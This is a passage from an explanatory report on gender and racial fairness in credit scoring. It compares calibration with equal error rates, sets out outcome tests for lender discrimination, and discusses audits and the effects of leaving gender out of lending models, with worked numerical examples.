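Liu and Liang also found that scores predicted default slightly better for men, as measured by the AUC, on most types of loan. A lower AUC for women means that the score is worse at distinguishing women who will default from women who won't, not that women's scores are too low. The invented lender's score is calibrated for both groups and has a slightly higher AUC for women (0.69) than for men (0.67), but the lender still wrongly denies twice as large a share of women as of men.

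Other evidence on gender is mixed. Coots and colleagues audited a platform whose model overestimated women's risk, which agrees with Liu and Liang. But in *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) found that women and men in the general population had nearly identical scores, including within racial groups and among people whose parents had similar incomes. In a 2025 version with the same title, they reported no meaningful differences by sex in the paper's later analyses, which include tests of calibration.

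These findings are compatible if the error is small or mostly affects particular lenders and subprime borrowers. A difference of one or two percentage points might matter to a woman near a cutoff but seem negligible to researchers studying racial gaps several times as large. The evidence does not support a general claim that US credit scores substantially overstate women's risk.

### Evidence on race

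The strongest evidence on calibration by race comes from Bakker and colleagues. They linked credit bureau records to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, so they could use the race people had reported on census forms instead of inferring it from names or addresses. They then compared each person's 2016 VantageScore 4.0 with whether that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next four years. The table gives the results for people born from 1978 to 1985 who scored 650.

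| Group | 90 or more days late within four years |
|---|---|
| Asian | 39% |
| White | 47% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| Black | 61% |

The score therefore understated the risk of Black borrowers compared with White borrowers, and overstated that of Asian borrowers. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded people who already had a late payment on record. They found a similar gap by family background. At a score of 650, 54% of people with parents in the bottom fifth of incomes fell behind, compared with 43% of those with parents in the top fifth.

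Bakker and colleagues built their own prediction from the same credit files and got results similar to VantageScore's, so the cause seems to be what the files contain rather than how VantageScore weighs it. The racial gap at a given score was largest among people in their early to mid-twenties, whose files were short. It shrank by age 30 but never closed.

VantageScore had tested the same score in 2022 and concluded that it was not biased against any racial group. The company had no records of individuals' race, so it used the racial makeup of their ZIP codes. When Bakker and colleagues repeated this method, they also found little sign of a gap, and they concluded that using ZIP codes was the main reason their results differed from VantageScore's.

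Estimating default rates by race from ZIP code averages can understate the gap between groups. Suppose two ZIP codes have equal numbers of people with a score of 650. Half of these people are Black in the first ZIP code and 10% are Black in the second, and everyone else is White. In both places, 61% of the Black residents with this score and 47% of the White residents fall behind on payments, so the overall rates are 54.0% and 48.4%. If a researcher has only these overall rates and weights them by each ZIP code's racial makeup, the estimates are 53.1% for Black residents and 50.4% for White residents. The estimated gap is less than 3 percentage points, while the true gap is 14.

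Like Bakker and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board found in a 2007 report that Black borrowers had higher delinquency rates than White borrowers with the same score. Its data on race, which drew on Social Security records, were better than theirs. However, Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found no such gap among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues suggest that this is because mortgage lenders use information beyond the score, or select applicants in ways that offset its errors.

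Credit scores put Black borrowers at a disadvantage when judged by balance, which compares the average scores of people with the same repayment outcome. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people with no 90-day delinquency from 2016 to 2020, Black borrowers' 2016 scores were about 70 points lower than White borrowers'. Among people who had such a delinquency, the gap was about 40 points. Even among 35-year-olds with no late payment of any kind from 1997 to 2020, the average score in 2012 was 773 for Black borrowers and 788 for White borrowers.

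A score depends only on what is in the credit file, so those Black borrowers' files must have differed in something other than late payments. The borrowers might have used more of their credit limits or had newer accounts. One known difference is that Black and Hispanic children are half as likely as White children to be authorized users on someone else's card, and being an authorized user tends to raise a young person's score.

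Correcting either problem would make the other worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if scores reflected the extra risk associated with race, and repayment stayed the same, the gap between Black and White borrowers' average scores would grow from 100 points to about 130. Black borrowers who repay would then have even lower scores. Raising Black borrowers' scores would help those who repay but would understate the group's risk even more.

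The conflict is much larger for race than for gender, because repayment differs much more. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans had been at least 90 days late on an account in the previous four years, so the odds of having been late were 4.8 times as high for Black Americans. If a lender defined default this way, and *v* and *c* were equal for both groups, a lender that wrongly denied 10% of the White applicants who would repay would wrongly deny 48% of the Black applicants who would repay.

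Differences in income explain only a small part of this gap. Black Americans in their twenties ranked about 16 percentiles lower in income than White Americans, and each percentile lower was associated with a delinquency rate 0.35 percentage points higher. Income therefore accounts for about 5.5 of the 37 percentage points, or 15%. More detailed measures of income and wealth raise that share to about a third at most. According to Bakker and colleagues, unequal loan terms are also unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the early delinquencies were on things like phone and utility bills, which have standard terms.

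Their calibration test has limits. It measures whether people fell behind on any account, but someone who misses a phone bill may still pay a mortgage. It also can't distinguish a correct prediction from one that helps cause the default, as when a low score leads to expensive credit that the borrower then fails to repay. Lenders can still discriminate even when scores understate Black borrowers' risk, and the researchers cite evidence of discrimination where loan officers have discretion.

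### Choosing between the standards

The main argument for calibration is that it lets a lender hold everyone to the same standard of risk. To equalize error rates without changing its score, the invented lender could approve 120 of the 400 women with a 20% risk, chosen by lottery, and deny 75 of the 500 men with an 8% risk.

| | Women, single cutoff | Men, single cutoff | Women, equal error rates | Men, equal error rates |
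|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 800 | 720 | 725 |
| Share of repayers denied | 36.0% | 17.6% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 28.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expected profit | $28,000 | $28,000 | $16,000 | $26,500 |

The profits are calculated as before, with the lender earning $100 on each repaid loan and losing $900 on each default. Equalizing error rates would cost the lender $13,500, or about a quarter of its profit. The 75 men could reasonably complain that the lender turned them down while lending to women with two and a half times their risk. Of the 120 women, 24 would also be worse off, because they would default and have it on their records.

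Lenders can narrow such gaps without setting cutoffs by gender or race. In *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) examined separate cutoffs for lower-income areas, which reduced the gap between areas in the share of non-defaulters the model correctly identified. But people on either side of an area's boundary would then face different standards for the same predicted risk.

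Error rates, like approval rates, depend on who applies. If 400 more women with a 4% risk applied to the invented lender, the share of women repayers it denies would fall from 36.0% to 25.2%, even though it would treat the original 1,000 women the same as before.

However, a bad model can easily meet the standard of calibration. Suppose the invented lender gave every woman a predicted risk of 11.2%, the average for women, and kept scoring men individually. The score would still be calibrated, because 11.2% of women do default. But with a 10% cutoff, the lender would deny all 1,000 women, including the 888 who would repay. It could have approved 600 of the women profitably by using the information it already had.

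Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *How Costly is Noise?* reports that credit scores predict default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Comparing error rates may reveal this weakness, which a calibration test can miss entirely. Requiring equal error rates would also give lenders a reason to collect better information on the people they predict poorly, since better predictions reduce both kinds of mistake.

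Another argument for equal error rates is that wrong decisions affect lenders and applicants differently. Atif and Giudici cite Kozodoi and colleagues (2022), who consider error rates particularly relevant to credit scoring because wrong approvals and wrong denials cost different amounts. The lender's cutoff reflects its own costs but leaves out the harm to applicants who are wrongly denied, who may have to borrow at a higher rate or give up buying a home. If women who would repay are denied twice as often as men who would repay, they bear more of that harm, however accurate the score is.

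Lenders can test calibration much more easily than error rates. They can check calibration among the borrowers they approved, although this leaves out the applicants who were denied because they scored above the cutoff. Calculating error rates requires reject inference, which means estimating how many denied applicants would have repaid, so the results would depend largely on the assumptions behind that estimate.

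Public mortgage data don't solve this problem, because they record lenders' decisions rather than repayment. Atif and Giudici tested four types of model on these data, and all four produced unequal errors across groups. When a model learns from past decisions, an "error" is a disagreement with the lender, so a model that perfectly copied a prejudiced lender would make no errors. Bakker and colleagues could compare repayers of different races only because credit bureaus record late payments on all of a person's accounts, even if a particular lender turned that person down.

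## What defaults and profits on past loans reveal

An outcome test uses the results of past loans to infer the standard a lender applied to each group. If a lender approves only the safest women but takes ordinary risks on men, its loans to women should perform better. But comparing all of a lender's loans to women with all of its loans to men can misidentify which group faced the stricter standard.

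### Becker's argument

The economist Gary Becker developed the idea behind outcome tests in 1957. His argument has four steps:

1. A lender uses what it knows about each applicant to estimate the profit it would make on a loan.
2. It approves applicants whose expected profit is above some minimum.
3. If it treats women and men alike, the minimum is the same for both. If it dislikes lending to women, it demands a higher profit from them.
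4. The least profitable women it approves will then earn it more than the least profitable men it approves.

Economists call applicants who barely meet the minimum "marginal". The invented lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default, so its expected profit at a default risk of *p* is 100 − 1,000*p* dollars. Suppose it approved men up to a 10% risk but women only up to 5%. On average, it would break even on a marginal man and earn $50 on a marginal woman. It would also miss out on profit by denying women with a risk between 5% and 10%, who would have been profitable on average. Many economists therefore doubted that bias could survive competition, since a rival could profit by lending to those women.

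Unlike the regression test, an outcome test does not require the researcher to know everything the lender knew. If loan officers correctly weigh a factor that is missing from the records, such as savings, their marginal loans to women and men will still earn the same profit.

Becker's test defines discrimination more narrowly than US law does. A lender that used gender to accurately predict default would earn the same on marginal loans to women and men, so it would pass the test even though it was breaking the law. A failed test also doesn't show the lender's motive. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* that a lender will earn more on marginal loans to a group whether it dislikes the group or wrongly thinks the group is unprofitable.

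### Why average default rates can mislead

Many studies use the average default rate of approved borrowers because it is easy to calculate, whereas marginal borrowers are hard to identify. The invented lender, which holds everyone to the same 10% cutoff, shows how using the average can go wrong.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Default rate of approved borrowers | 5.3% | 6.5% |
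| Average profit per loan | $47 | $35 |
| Profit per loan at the riskiest approved level (8%) | $20 | $20 |

The riskiest women and men the lender approves are equally risky and equally profitable, which suggests that it holds both to the same standard. It still denies women more often, and the women it approves default less and bring in more profit on average. The averages differ because two-thirds of the approved women are at the safest level, compared with three-eighths of the approved men. Borrowers at that level would get a loan under almost any standard, so their repayment is weak evidence of where the cutoff is. Economists call this the inframarginality problem.

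Average default rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose a lender approves men with a default risk of up to 10% but women only up to 7%. Half of the men it approves have a 2% risk and half have a 9% risk, so 5.5% of them default. All of the women it approves have a 6% risk. Approved women default more often than approved men, yet the lender rejects women with a 9% risk while lending to men with the same risk.

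*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found the same problem in real data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. In that setting, a search that finds something illegal is the equivalent of a repaid loan, and average success rates could be misleading. The paper's alternative, the threshold test, estimates each group's distribution of risk and the cutoff applied to it at the same time. Its weakness is that the results depend on the shape the researcher assumes for the distribution, which the data alone cannot determine.

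### Combining default rates with approval rates

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a test that needs only two figures for each group, the approval rate and the repayment rate. They infer that a lender holds women to a stricter standard only if it approves women less often than men *and* the approved women repay more often than the approved men. If just one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

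They prove that this inference is correct as long as women's share of the applicants only rises or only falls as predicted risk increases. One group, either women or men, is then safer than the other throughout the range of risk.

- If women are the safer group, a shared cutoff would approve them at least as often as men. A lower approval rate for women therefore means a stricter cutoff.
- If women are the riskier group, a shared cutoff would leave approved women at least as likely to default as approved men. A lower default rate for women therefore means a stricter cutoff.

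A lender that approves women less often than men and sees them repay better must have a stricter cutoff for women in both cases, so a researcher doesn't need to know which case applies.

The invented lender would fail this combined test even though it treats everyone alike, because its applicants do not meet the condition. Women's share of applicants falls from 57% at the 4% risk level to 29% at the 8% level, then rises to 67% at the 20% level. Gaebler and Goel give a similar example and explain that the test can go wrong when repayment is much easier to predict in one group than in the other. This is a particular concern for gender in markets where women have less credit history on file, since a model with little information about women will give most of them similar scores.

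The condition seems to hold approximately, at least for race. Gaebler and Goel checked it for Black, Hispanic and White applicants on an online lending platform, and for law school applicants, criminal defendants and people stopped by police. They then simulated lenders and other decision-makers with many different cutoffs. When the combined test indicated discrimination, it was nearly always right, while the test based on average outcomes often indicated discrimination against the group that had been treated better. The platform had repayment records only for people who got loans, so the other applicants' risk was an estimate. The researchers did not compare women with men.

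Two findings on US mortgages suggest that lenders hold women who apply alone to a stricter standard. Lenders denied them more often than men in 2024, and the Urban Institute found slightly lower default rates among women who had borrowed alone in earlier years. But these figures cover different years and were not adjusted to describe the same lenders, so combining them is not a proper use of the test.

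### The claim that women face a higher bar

In their guide for CGAP, a financial inclusion group based at the World Bank, Caire and Fernandez Vidal argue that women's better repayment "implies" that lenders hold women to a higher standard. They reason that if a lender assessed both groups equally accurately, the women and men it approved would be equally risky. The invented lender is a counterexample because its predictions are accurate for both groups, yet the women it approves are safer than the men.

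Equal shares of bad loans among women and men also cannot establish that a lender holds both to the same standard, as the example of the lender with the 7% and 10% cutoffs showed. The guide draws that conclusion about AB Bank Zambia, where the shares were equal after the bank began giving women extra points in its credit score.

A lender that tried to equalize the averages could end up with a double standard. In the guide's made-up example, a lender that aims for 4% bad loans in each group approves women who score above 20 but only men who score above 60. It denies men who score from 51 to 60, even though 6% of their loans would go bad, compared with 8% for the lowest-scoring women it approves.

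The guide has better evidence for its claim in data from TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa whose score did not use gender. Caire and Fernandez Vidal sorted about 15,000 "buy now, pay later" loans into five bands by score and calculated the share that went bad in each.

| Risk band | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 2.5% | 1.9% | +0.6 points |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.1% | −1.8 points |
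| 3 | 6.7% | 8.5% | −1.8 points |
| 4 | 9.3% | 10.2% | −0.9 points |
| 5 (riskiest) | 11.9% | 13.0% | −1.1 points |
| All loans | 6.4% | 8.1% | −1.7 points |

Comparing women and men with similar scores removes much of the inframarginality problem. With each score band weighted equally, women's bad rate is 1.0 point lower than men's, so some of the overall gap of 1.7 points exists because a larger share of women were in the safer bands. The remaining gap suggests that the score overstated women's risk relative to men's. A single cutoff on that score would then require women to have a lower actual risk than men to be approved, even though the bank ignored gender.

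The riskiest band matters most because it is closest to the bank's cutoff. The gap there is 1.1 points, but if the five bands have about the same number of borrowers, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 2.5 points. The bands are also wide enough that women and men in the same band may have somewhat different scores. A larger sample of borrowers just above the cutoff would give a clearer answer. The bank could also approve some randomly chosen applicants just below the cutoff and compare how the women and men repay.

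Lenders in other countries may well hold women to a higher standard, as experiments with loan officers in Chile and Turkey suggest. These experiments are better evidence than repayment rates because they compared how officers treated similar applications.

### Marginal borrowers at a British lender

Dobbie and colleagues isolated marginal borrowers at a British lender whose average first loan was about £290, at an annual percentage rate of about 660%. They studied 45,507 first-time applications from 2012 to 2014, decided by 254 loan examiners. The lender assigned applicants to the examiners in each branch by blind rotation, except that it matched immigrants with examiners of the same background. Chance therefore determined whether an applicant saw a strict or a lenient examiner. Applicants were 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan with the most lenient examiner than with the strictest.

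In a made-up example, a strict examiner and a lenient examiner each see 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Loans by the strict examiner | 60 | 60 |
| Loans by the lenient examiner | 70 | 70 |
| Total profit, strict examiner | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Total profit, lenient examiner | £17,000 | £16,000 |
| Profit on each extra loan | £200 | £100 |

Because the lender assigned applicants by rotation, the women each examiner saw should be alike on average. The lenient examiner's additional £2,000 must then come from the 10 extra loans to women. These 10 women are marginal, since they got a loan only because they saw the lenient examiner. They earned the lender £200 each, compared with £100 for each marginal man, which suggests that the examiners held women to a stricter standard. In general,

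$$\text{profit per marginal loan} = \frac{\text{profit per applicant (lenient)} - \text{profit per applicant (strict)}}{\text{share given loans (lenient)} - \text{share given loans (strict)}}$$

For the women in the example, this is (170 − 150) / (0.70 − 0.60) = £200. The calculation doesn't require guessing how denied applicants would have repaid.

The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that examiners affect profit only by deciding who gets a loan, which is plausible here because they could not change the interest rate, amount or repayment schedule. The second is that a lenient examiner would approve anyone a strict examiner would. The third is that applicants are assigned to examiners effectively at random, and Dobbie and colleagues found that strict and lenient examiners saw similar applicants.

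Profit here is everything a borrower paid the lender minus everything the lender paid out, including on later loans. The standard error in the table shows how much each estimate could vary by chance. The true difference usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Difference in profit per marginal loan | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants minus native-born applicants | +£570 | £173 |
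| Older minus younger applicants | +£348 | £163 |
| Women minus men | −£10 | £128 |

The results indicate substantial bias against immigrants and older people. Marginal immigrants were nearly four times as profitable as marginal native-born applicants, so the lender was giving up profit by denying similar immigrants. For gender, the estimated difference in profit is close to zero, but the true difference could be anywhere from about £260 in one direction to £240 in the other, a wide range given that the average profit per loan was £267. When the researchers estimated all three differences together, the estimate for women became +£119, which could also have been due to chance. The study therefore found no evidence of bias against women, but it could easily have missed such bias.

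The results were different when measured by average profits. The gap for immigrants was only £102, less than a fifth of the gap at the margin, and there also appeared to be bias against women. Dobbie and colleagues call the result for women incorrect. That claim is too strong, because their estimate for marginal women and men is too imprecise to rule out moderate bias.

They attribute the bias against immigrants and older applicants to the examiners' pay. Examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Most of the lender's profit came later, when customers borrowed again. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run, so an examiner seeking a bonus had reason to deny them. Women and men with the same expected profit were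 about equally likely to default early.

This explanation also shows how bias can survive competition. Most examiners left within six months, but profits took years to arrive, so the lender could hardly base examiners' pay on profits. Its rivals would face the same problem.

When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test using early default instead of long-run profit, they found no significant difference for any group. An outcome test can therefore give different results depending on whether the researcher counts defaults or profits. The default estimates were imprecise, however. Marginal women were an estimated 8.3 percentage points less likely to default than marginal men, with a standard error of 11.9 points.

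The researchers also note that little is known about how such expensive credit affects borrowers, so a lender's bias against a group could in principle spare some of its members a harmful debt.

### Profits when each borrower pays a different rate

The British examiners could only approve or deny loans. Many online lenders also set a different interest rate for each borrower, which gives researchers another way around the inframarginality problem. If a lender prices every loan to earn the same expected return, marginal and average returns are equal, and a group's mix of safe and risky borrowers should not affect its average return.

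Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing after a default and wants an expected return of 8%. It must set the interest rate *r* so that

$$(1-p)(1+r) = 1.08$$

Suppose a lender sets interest rates so that it expects to earn 8% on every loan. It charges 12.5% to a borrower with a 4% default risk and 17.4% to one with an 8% risk. If it believes a woman has an 8% risk when her true risk is 6%, it charges her 17.4% and earns an average of 10.3% on borrowers like her. An unusually high return on a group can therefore be a sign that its members are paying too much for their actual risk.

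Coots and colleagues applied this test to the 79,251 personal loans that a US platform made in 2019, in an audit they released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement. For each group, the researchers combined all the payments and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate *R* at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent:

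$$\text{amount lent} = \sum_{t} \frac{\text{repayments in month } t}{(1+R)^{t/12}}$$

This measure accounts for how much borrowers repaid and how soon. The table compares it with the annual percentage rate (APR) borrowers paid and how often they defaulted.

| Group | Annual return to lender | Average APR | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |
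| Black borrowers | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| White borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.1% | 10.6% |

Women paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less, so loans to women were more profitable. Black borrowers, by contrast, got better terms than White borrowers relative to their risk, because the higher rates they paid did not cover the higher losses on their loans. Within each racial group, loans to men earned less than loans to women.

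The gap of 0.8 percentage points between women and men is worth only about $40 a year to the lender on each loan. Women borrowed about $9,400 on average, and the average balance on a loan repaid monthly is roughly half the original amount.

### Other explanations for the gap in returns

The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, as compensation for the uncertainty. Men and Black borrowers were riskier than others, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. This preference should have made loans to men slightly more profitable than loans to women, so it can't explain why they were less profitable.

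If men compare offers more carefully than women and accept only cheap ones, their loans will be less profitable even when the platform's offers are fair. To test whether this explained the gaps in returns, Coots and colleagues used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The gaps were similar, which suggests that comparing offers did not cause them.

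The check is not conclusive. Only about 15% of approved applicants accepted an offer, so the researchers had to predict returns for many people from the repayments of a small and possibly unusual minority. Men accepted slightly less often than women (13.8% compared with 15.4%), as one would expect if men were choosier. By contrast, Black applicants accepted more often than White applicants, so there is little sign that choosier borrowers explain the low returns on loans to Black applicants.

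The platform might also have charged more to people it expected to accept a high price. The profit test cannot distinguish this from errors in predicting risk. Coots and colleagues do not consider this limitation a flaw because, they argue, US courts accept only differences in creditworthiness as a reason for unequal loan terms, so women would have grounds for complaint in either case.

### Errors in predicting risk

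The researchers favor the explanation that the platform misjudged risk. The platform would not share its risk score, so they built their own version using boosted trees and the same inputs. This model, which did not use gender or race, was accurate for men but slightly overstated women's risk. It was also accurate for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but noticeably understated Black borrowers' risk.

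The reconstructed model could differ from the real one, so Coots and colleagues also compared borrowers who paid the same APR. Since the platform charged more for higher predicted risk, these borrowers should have had similar scores. At the same APR, women defaulted slightly less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. The platform's own score therefore probably had the same errors as the reconstructed model. An outside auditor could repeat this check at other lenders without access to their models.

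One possible cause is that the permitted inputs leave out something that affects repayment and differs between groups. The researchers give the example of friends and relatives who can help in an emergency. Two people with identical incomes and credit records may have different chances of keeping up payments after a job loss, but a blind model would give them the same score. The audit could not establish whether this was the cause.

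The researchers then added the estimated probabilities of each borrower's gender and race to the model. This corrected the errors for every group but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A model can therefore systematically misjudge the risk of a whole group and still rank borrowers almost as well as a model without those errors.

They also simulated what would happen if the platform used the gender-aware and race-aware model, which US law would not allow.

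| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | About +1 point | Little change |

Women would gain mainly through approvals. Their average APR would not fall, even if the platform had been overcharging them. One possible reason is that the newly approved women would be riskier than those it already approved, and their higher rates would offset the reductions for others.

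### Limits of the audit

The platform could not infer a gender for 17% of borrowers. This group defaulted at a rate of 12.3%, higher than the rate for either women or men, and the comparison of returns excludes it. A model fitted to all borrowers should be about right on average, so if it overstated women's risk and was accurate for men, it probably understated the risk of this group. If most of the group were women, the true gap between women and men would be smaller than the audit found.

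Three-year loans made in 2019 were still running during the COVID-19 pandemic, which no lender could have priced in. If job losses or government support affected women's and men's repayment differently, some of the gap in returns would reflect that shock rather than a lasting error in the model. The margins of error don't account for this, because all the borrowers lived through the same pandemic. Audits of loans from other years would help show how much of the gap was due to the pandemic.

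Comparing returns also cannot detect discrimination in approvals. If the platform had rejected half of all women at random and priced loans to the rest correctly, its returns on women and men would have been equal. The simulated rise in women's approvals is only indirect evidence about such discrimination, because the model behind it was trained on repayment data from people the platform had already approved.

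## What happens when gender is left out of the model

A credit model is gender-aware if it uses the applicant's gender as an input and gender-blind if it doesn't. At the US platform that Coots and colleagues audited, the gender-blind model overestimated women's risk of default, and adding gender corrected the error. A gender-blind model can make the same kind of error wherever women and men with identical records default at different rates.

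Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records. Of these, 200 are women, who default at a rate of 9%, and 800 are men, who default at 12%. A blind model can't tell them apart, so it gives everyone the average risk:

$$\frac{200 \times 9\% + 800 \times 12\%}{1{,}000} = 11.4\%$$

A lender with a 10% cutoff rejects all 1,000 applicants. If it knew which applicants were women, it would approve them and still reject the men. With the same $100 gain on each repaid loan and $900 loss on each default as before, it would make an average of $10 on each loan to a woman.

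If the lender approves everyone and sets interest rates by risk, the women overpay. The table assumes one-year loans, no recovery after a default and a target return of 8%.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 9% | 12% |
| Interest rate, gender-aware model | 18.7% | 22.7% |
| Interest rate, gender-blind model | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Effect of leaving gender out | +3.2 points | −0.8 points |

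The women lose more than each man gains because the men outnumber them and pull the average toward their own risk. If *w* is women's share of the people with a given record, and *p* is the default rate of the men (*m*) or women (*f*) among them, then

$$\text{overestimate of women's risk} = (1-w)(p_m - p_f)$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 percentage points. With 800 women and 200 men, the blind model would predict a 9.6% risk for every applicant. The lender would then approve everyone and lose money on the 200 men.

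### When gender adds information

Leaving gender out matters only if gender still predicts default after controlling for the model's other inputs. A raw gap in default rates between men and women is therefore not enough to show that a model without gender misestimates women's risk.

Leaving gender out can also favor women. If women defaulted more often than men with the same record, a model without gender would understate women's risk, and adding gender would raise their interest rates. In the US audit, the model that left out race understated Black borrowers' risk in the same way.

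The German Credit dataset doesn't provide reliable evidence about gender differences in default, because the group usually labeled "women" includes single men. This affects the default rates Hurlin and colleagues report from it, 35.2% for women and 27.7% for men. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley, who studies discrimination by lending models, argues for using gender only in settings like the one she examined, where women were better risks than men and a minority of borrowers.

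### Proxies

A proxy is an input that carries information about gender, such as an occupation that employs mostly women. Proxies can help women as well as harm them, though critics of gender-blind models often point to the harm.

Suppose the lender in the opening example learns that 150 of the women and 50 of the men are nurses, and that being a nurse has no effect of its own on default. The average risk is 9.75% among the nurses and 11.8% among everyone else. With a 10% cutoff, the lender now approves all 200 nurses and still rejects everyone else, including the 50 women in other jobs. The model has partly recovered the missing information about gender, which helps most of the women and a few of the men.

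A model that leaves out gender can also be wrong when it has no proxies for gender, as *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) points out. The records in the opening example were identical, so the model could not have inferred anyone's gender from them, but it still overstated women's risk.

### Car loans with and without gender

In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) studied 79,386 car loans that a large European bank made from 2003 to 2009. They had the bank's own records with gender included, which most researchers lack. Women took out 27% of the loans. The bank counted a loan as bad after two missed monthly payments in a row, which happened on 1.30% of women's loans and 1.82% of men's.

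The researchers fitted two logistic regressions, one with gender and one without, to 63,509 of the loans and tested them on the other 15,877. Both models also used the same 11 inputs, such as the down payment, the age of the car, income, occupation and marital status. With those inputs held constant, women's odds of default were 37% lower than men's.

When the researchers removed gender from the model, the weights on the other inputs shifted as expected if those inputs were acting as proxies for gender. Working in a mostly female occupation lowered the predicted odds of default by 40% in the model with gender and by 46% in the model without it. The model without gender also gave more favorable predictions for divorced, widowed and low-income borrowers, groups in which women were more common.

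Removing gender had almost no effect on accuracy, with an AUC of 0.890 on the test loans either way. But it changed who would get a loan. The researchers simulated a lender that rejects 60% of applicants. They included only unmarried applicants because husbands often apply on behalf of a couple.

| | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model without gender | 54% | 65% |
| Model with gender | 45% | 71% |

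Women did better with the model that used gender, but it widened the gap between women and men: women's approval rate was 1.3 times men's without gender in the model and 1.9 times with it. An auditor who wanted equal approval rates would prefer the model without gender, while one who wanted predictions to match each group's risk would prefer the model that used it.

The AUC is a poor guide to these effects. In the opening example, a model without gender has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score. Adding gender raises the AUC only to 0.524, even though this change determines whether 200 women can borrow. A lender that judges its models by AUC alone would see little reason to prefer either one.

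Andreeva and Matuszyk also removed the inputs most closely tied to gender, which were marital status, income and occupation. The blind model's AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.881, a small but statistically significant loss, so those inputs evidently predict default for reasons unrelated to gender. Removing proxies can also hurt the women it is meant to protect. For example, the lender described earlier would go back to rejecting the nurses if it stopped asking about occupation.

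The car-loan data cover only people the bank had approved. The simulated rejections therefore show how two models would re-sort existing borrowers. The effect on all applicants could be larger or smaller.

### Guessing gender from the other inputs

Navya and colleagues treat the presence of proxies for gender as evidence of bias. Using the Taiwan credit card data, they trained models to predict each cardholder's gender from the other inputs. The best model had an AUC of 0.65, and age was the most useful input. They infer that credit models built on such inputs have a hidden gender bias, even though all 12 of their credit models passed the usual fairness tests. The adverse impact ratio reached 0.99, and error rates for women and men were nearly equal.

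How well gender can be predicted from a model's inputs doesn't show whether its scores are accurate for both women and men. Suppose 50% of women and 20% of men use more than 90% of their credit limits. Among both women and men, 12% of those above that level default, compared with 6% of the rest. Predicting gender from whether someone is above 90% would give an AUC of 0.65, yet a score based on the same information would predict the correct default rates for both groups.

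| | AUC for guessing gender | Women's average predicted risk | Women's actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical records | 0.50 | 11.4% | 9% |
| Records that differ in credit use | 0.65 | 9% | 9% |

The model misjudges women when their gender is impossible to guess and judges them correctly when it is fairly easy to guess. The second lender would still reject more women than men at a 10% cutoff and might have to justify using that input. That would depend on approval rates and business need, which the accuracy of a gender-guessing model doesn't measure.

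The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Age contributed differently to women's and men's predicted risk, and they took this as a sign that the model's logic differed by gender. But a model without gender as an input assigns the same contributions to a woman and a man with identical records, so the average contributions can differ only because the women and men in the data have different records.

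Navya and colleagues are right that deleting the gender column leaves information about gender in the remaining data. They could have tested whether this biases a credit model by comparing the default rates of women and men with the same score, since the Taiwan data include both sex and repayment.

### A simulation of three legal regimes

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses the Home Credit data to simulate how a lender's models would change under three legal regimes. Ovchinnikov (2022) describes these regimes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*. The country examples come from *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers.

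| Regime | May the lender collect gender? | May it use gender in lending decisions? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Singapore |
| 2 | Yes | No | European Union, Canada |
| 3 | No | No | United States |

By one measure, leaving gender out of the model increased discrimination nearly 2.8-fold and cut profits by about 0.25%. In one simulation described in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, using gender lowered women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

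In a logistic regression, leaving gender out shifts the weights on the other inputs, as it did for the car loans. In more complex models, it also affects which inputs the builder creates and keeps. For example, a builder who knows applicants' gender can compare each woman's work experience with that of other women. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) summarizes an early version of the study, in which inputs that relied on gender were on average 19 times more important for women than for men.

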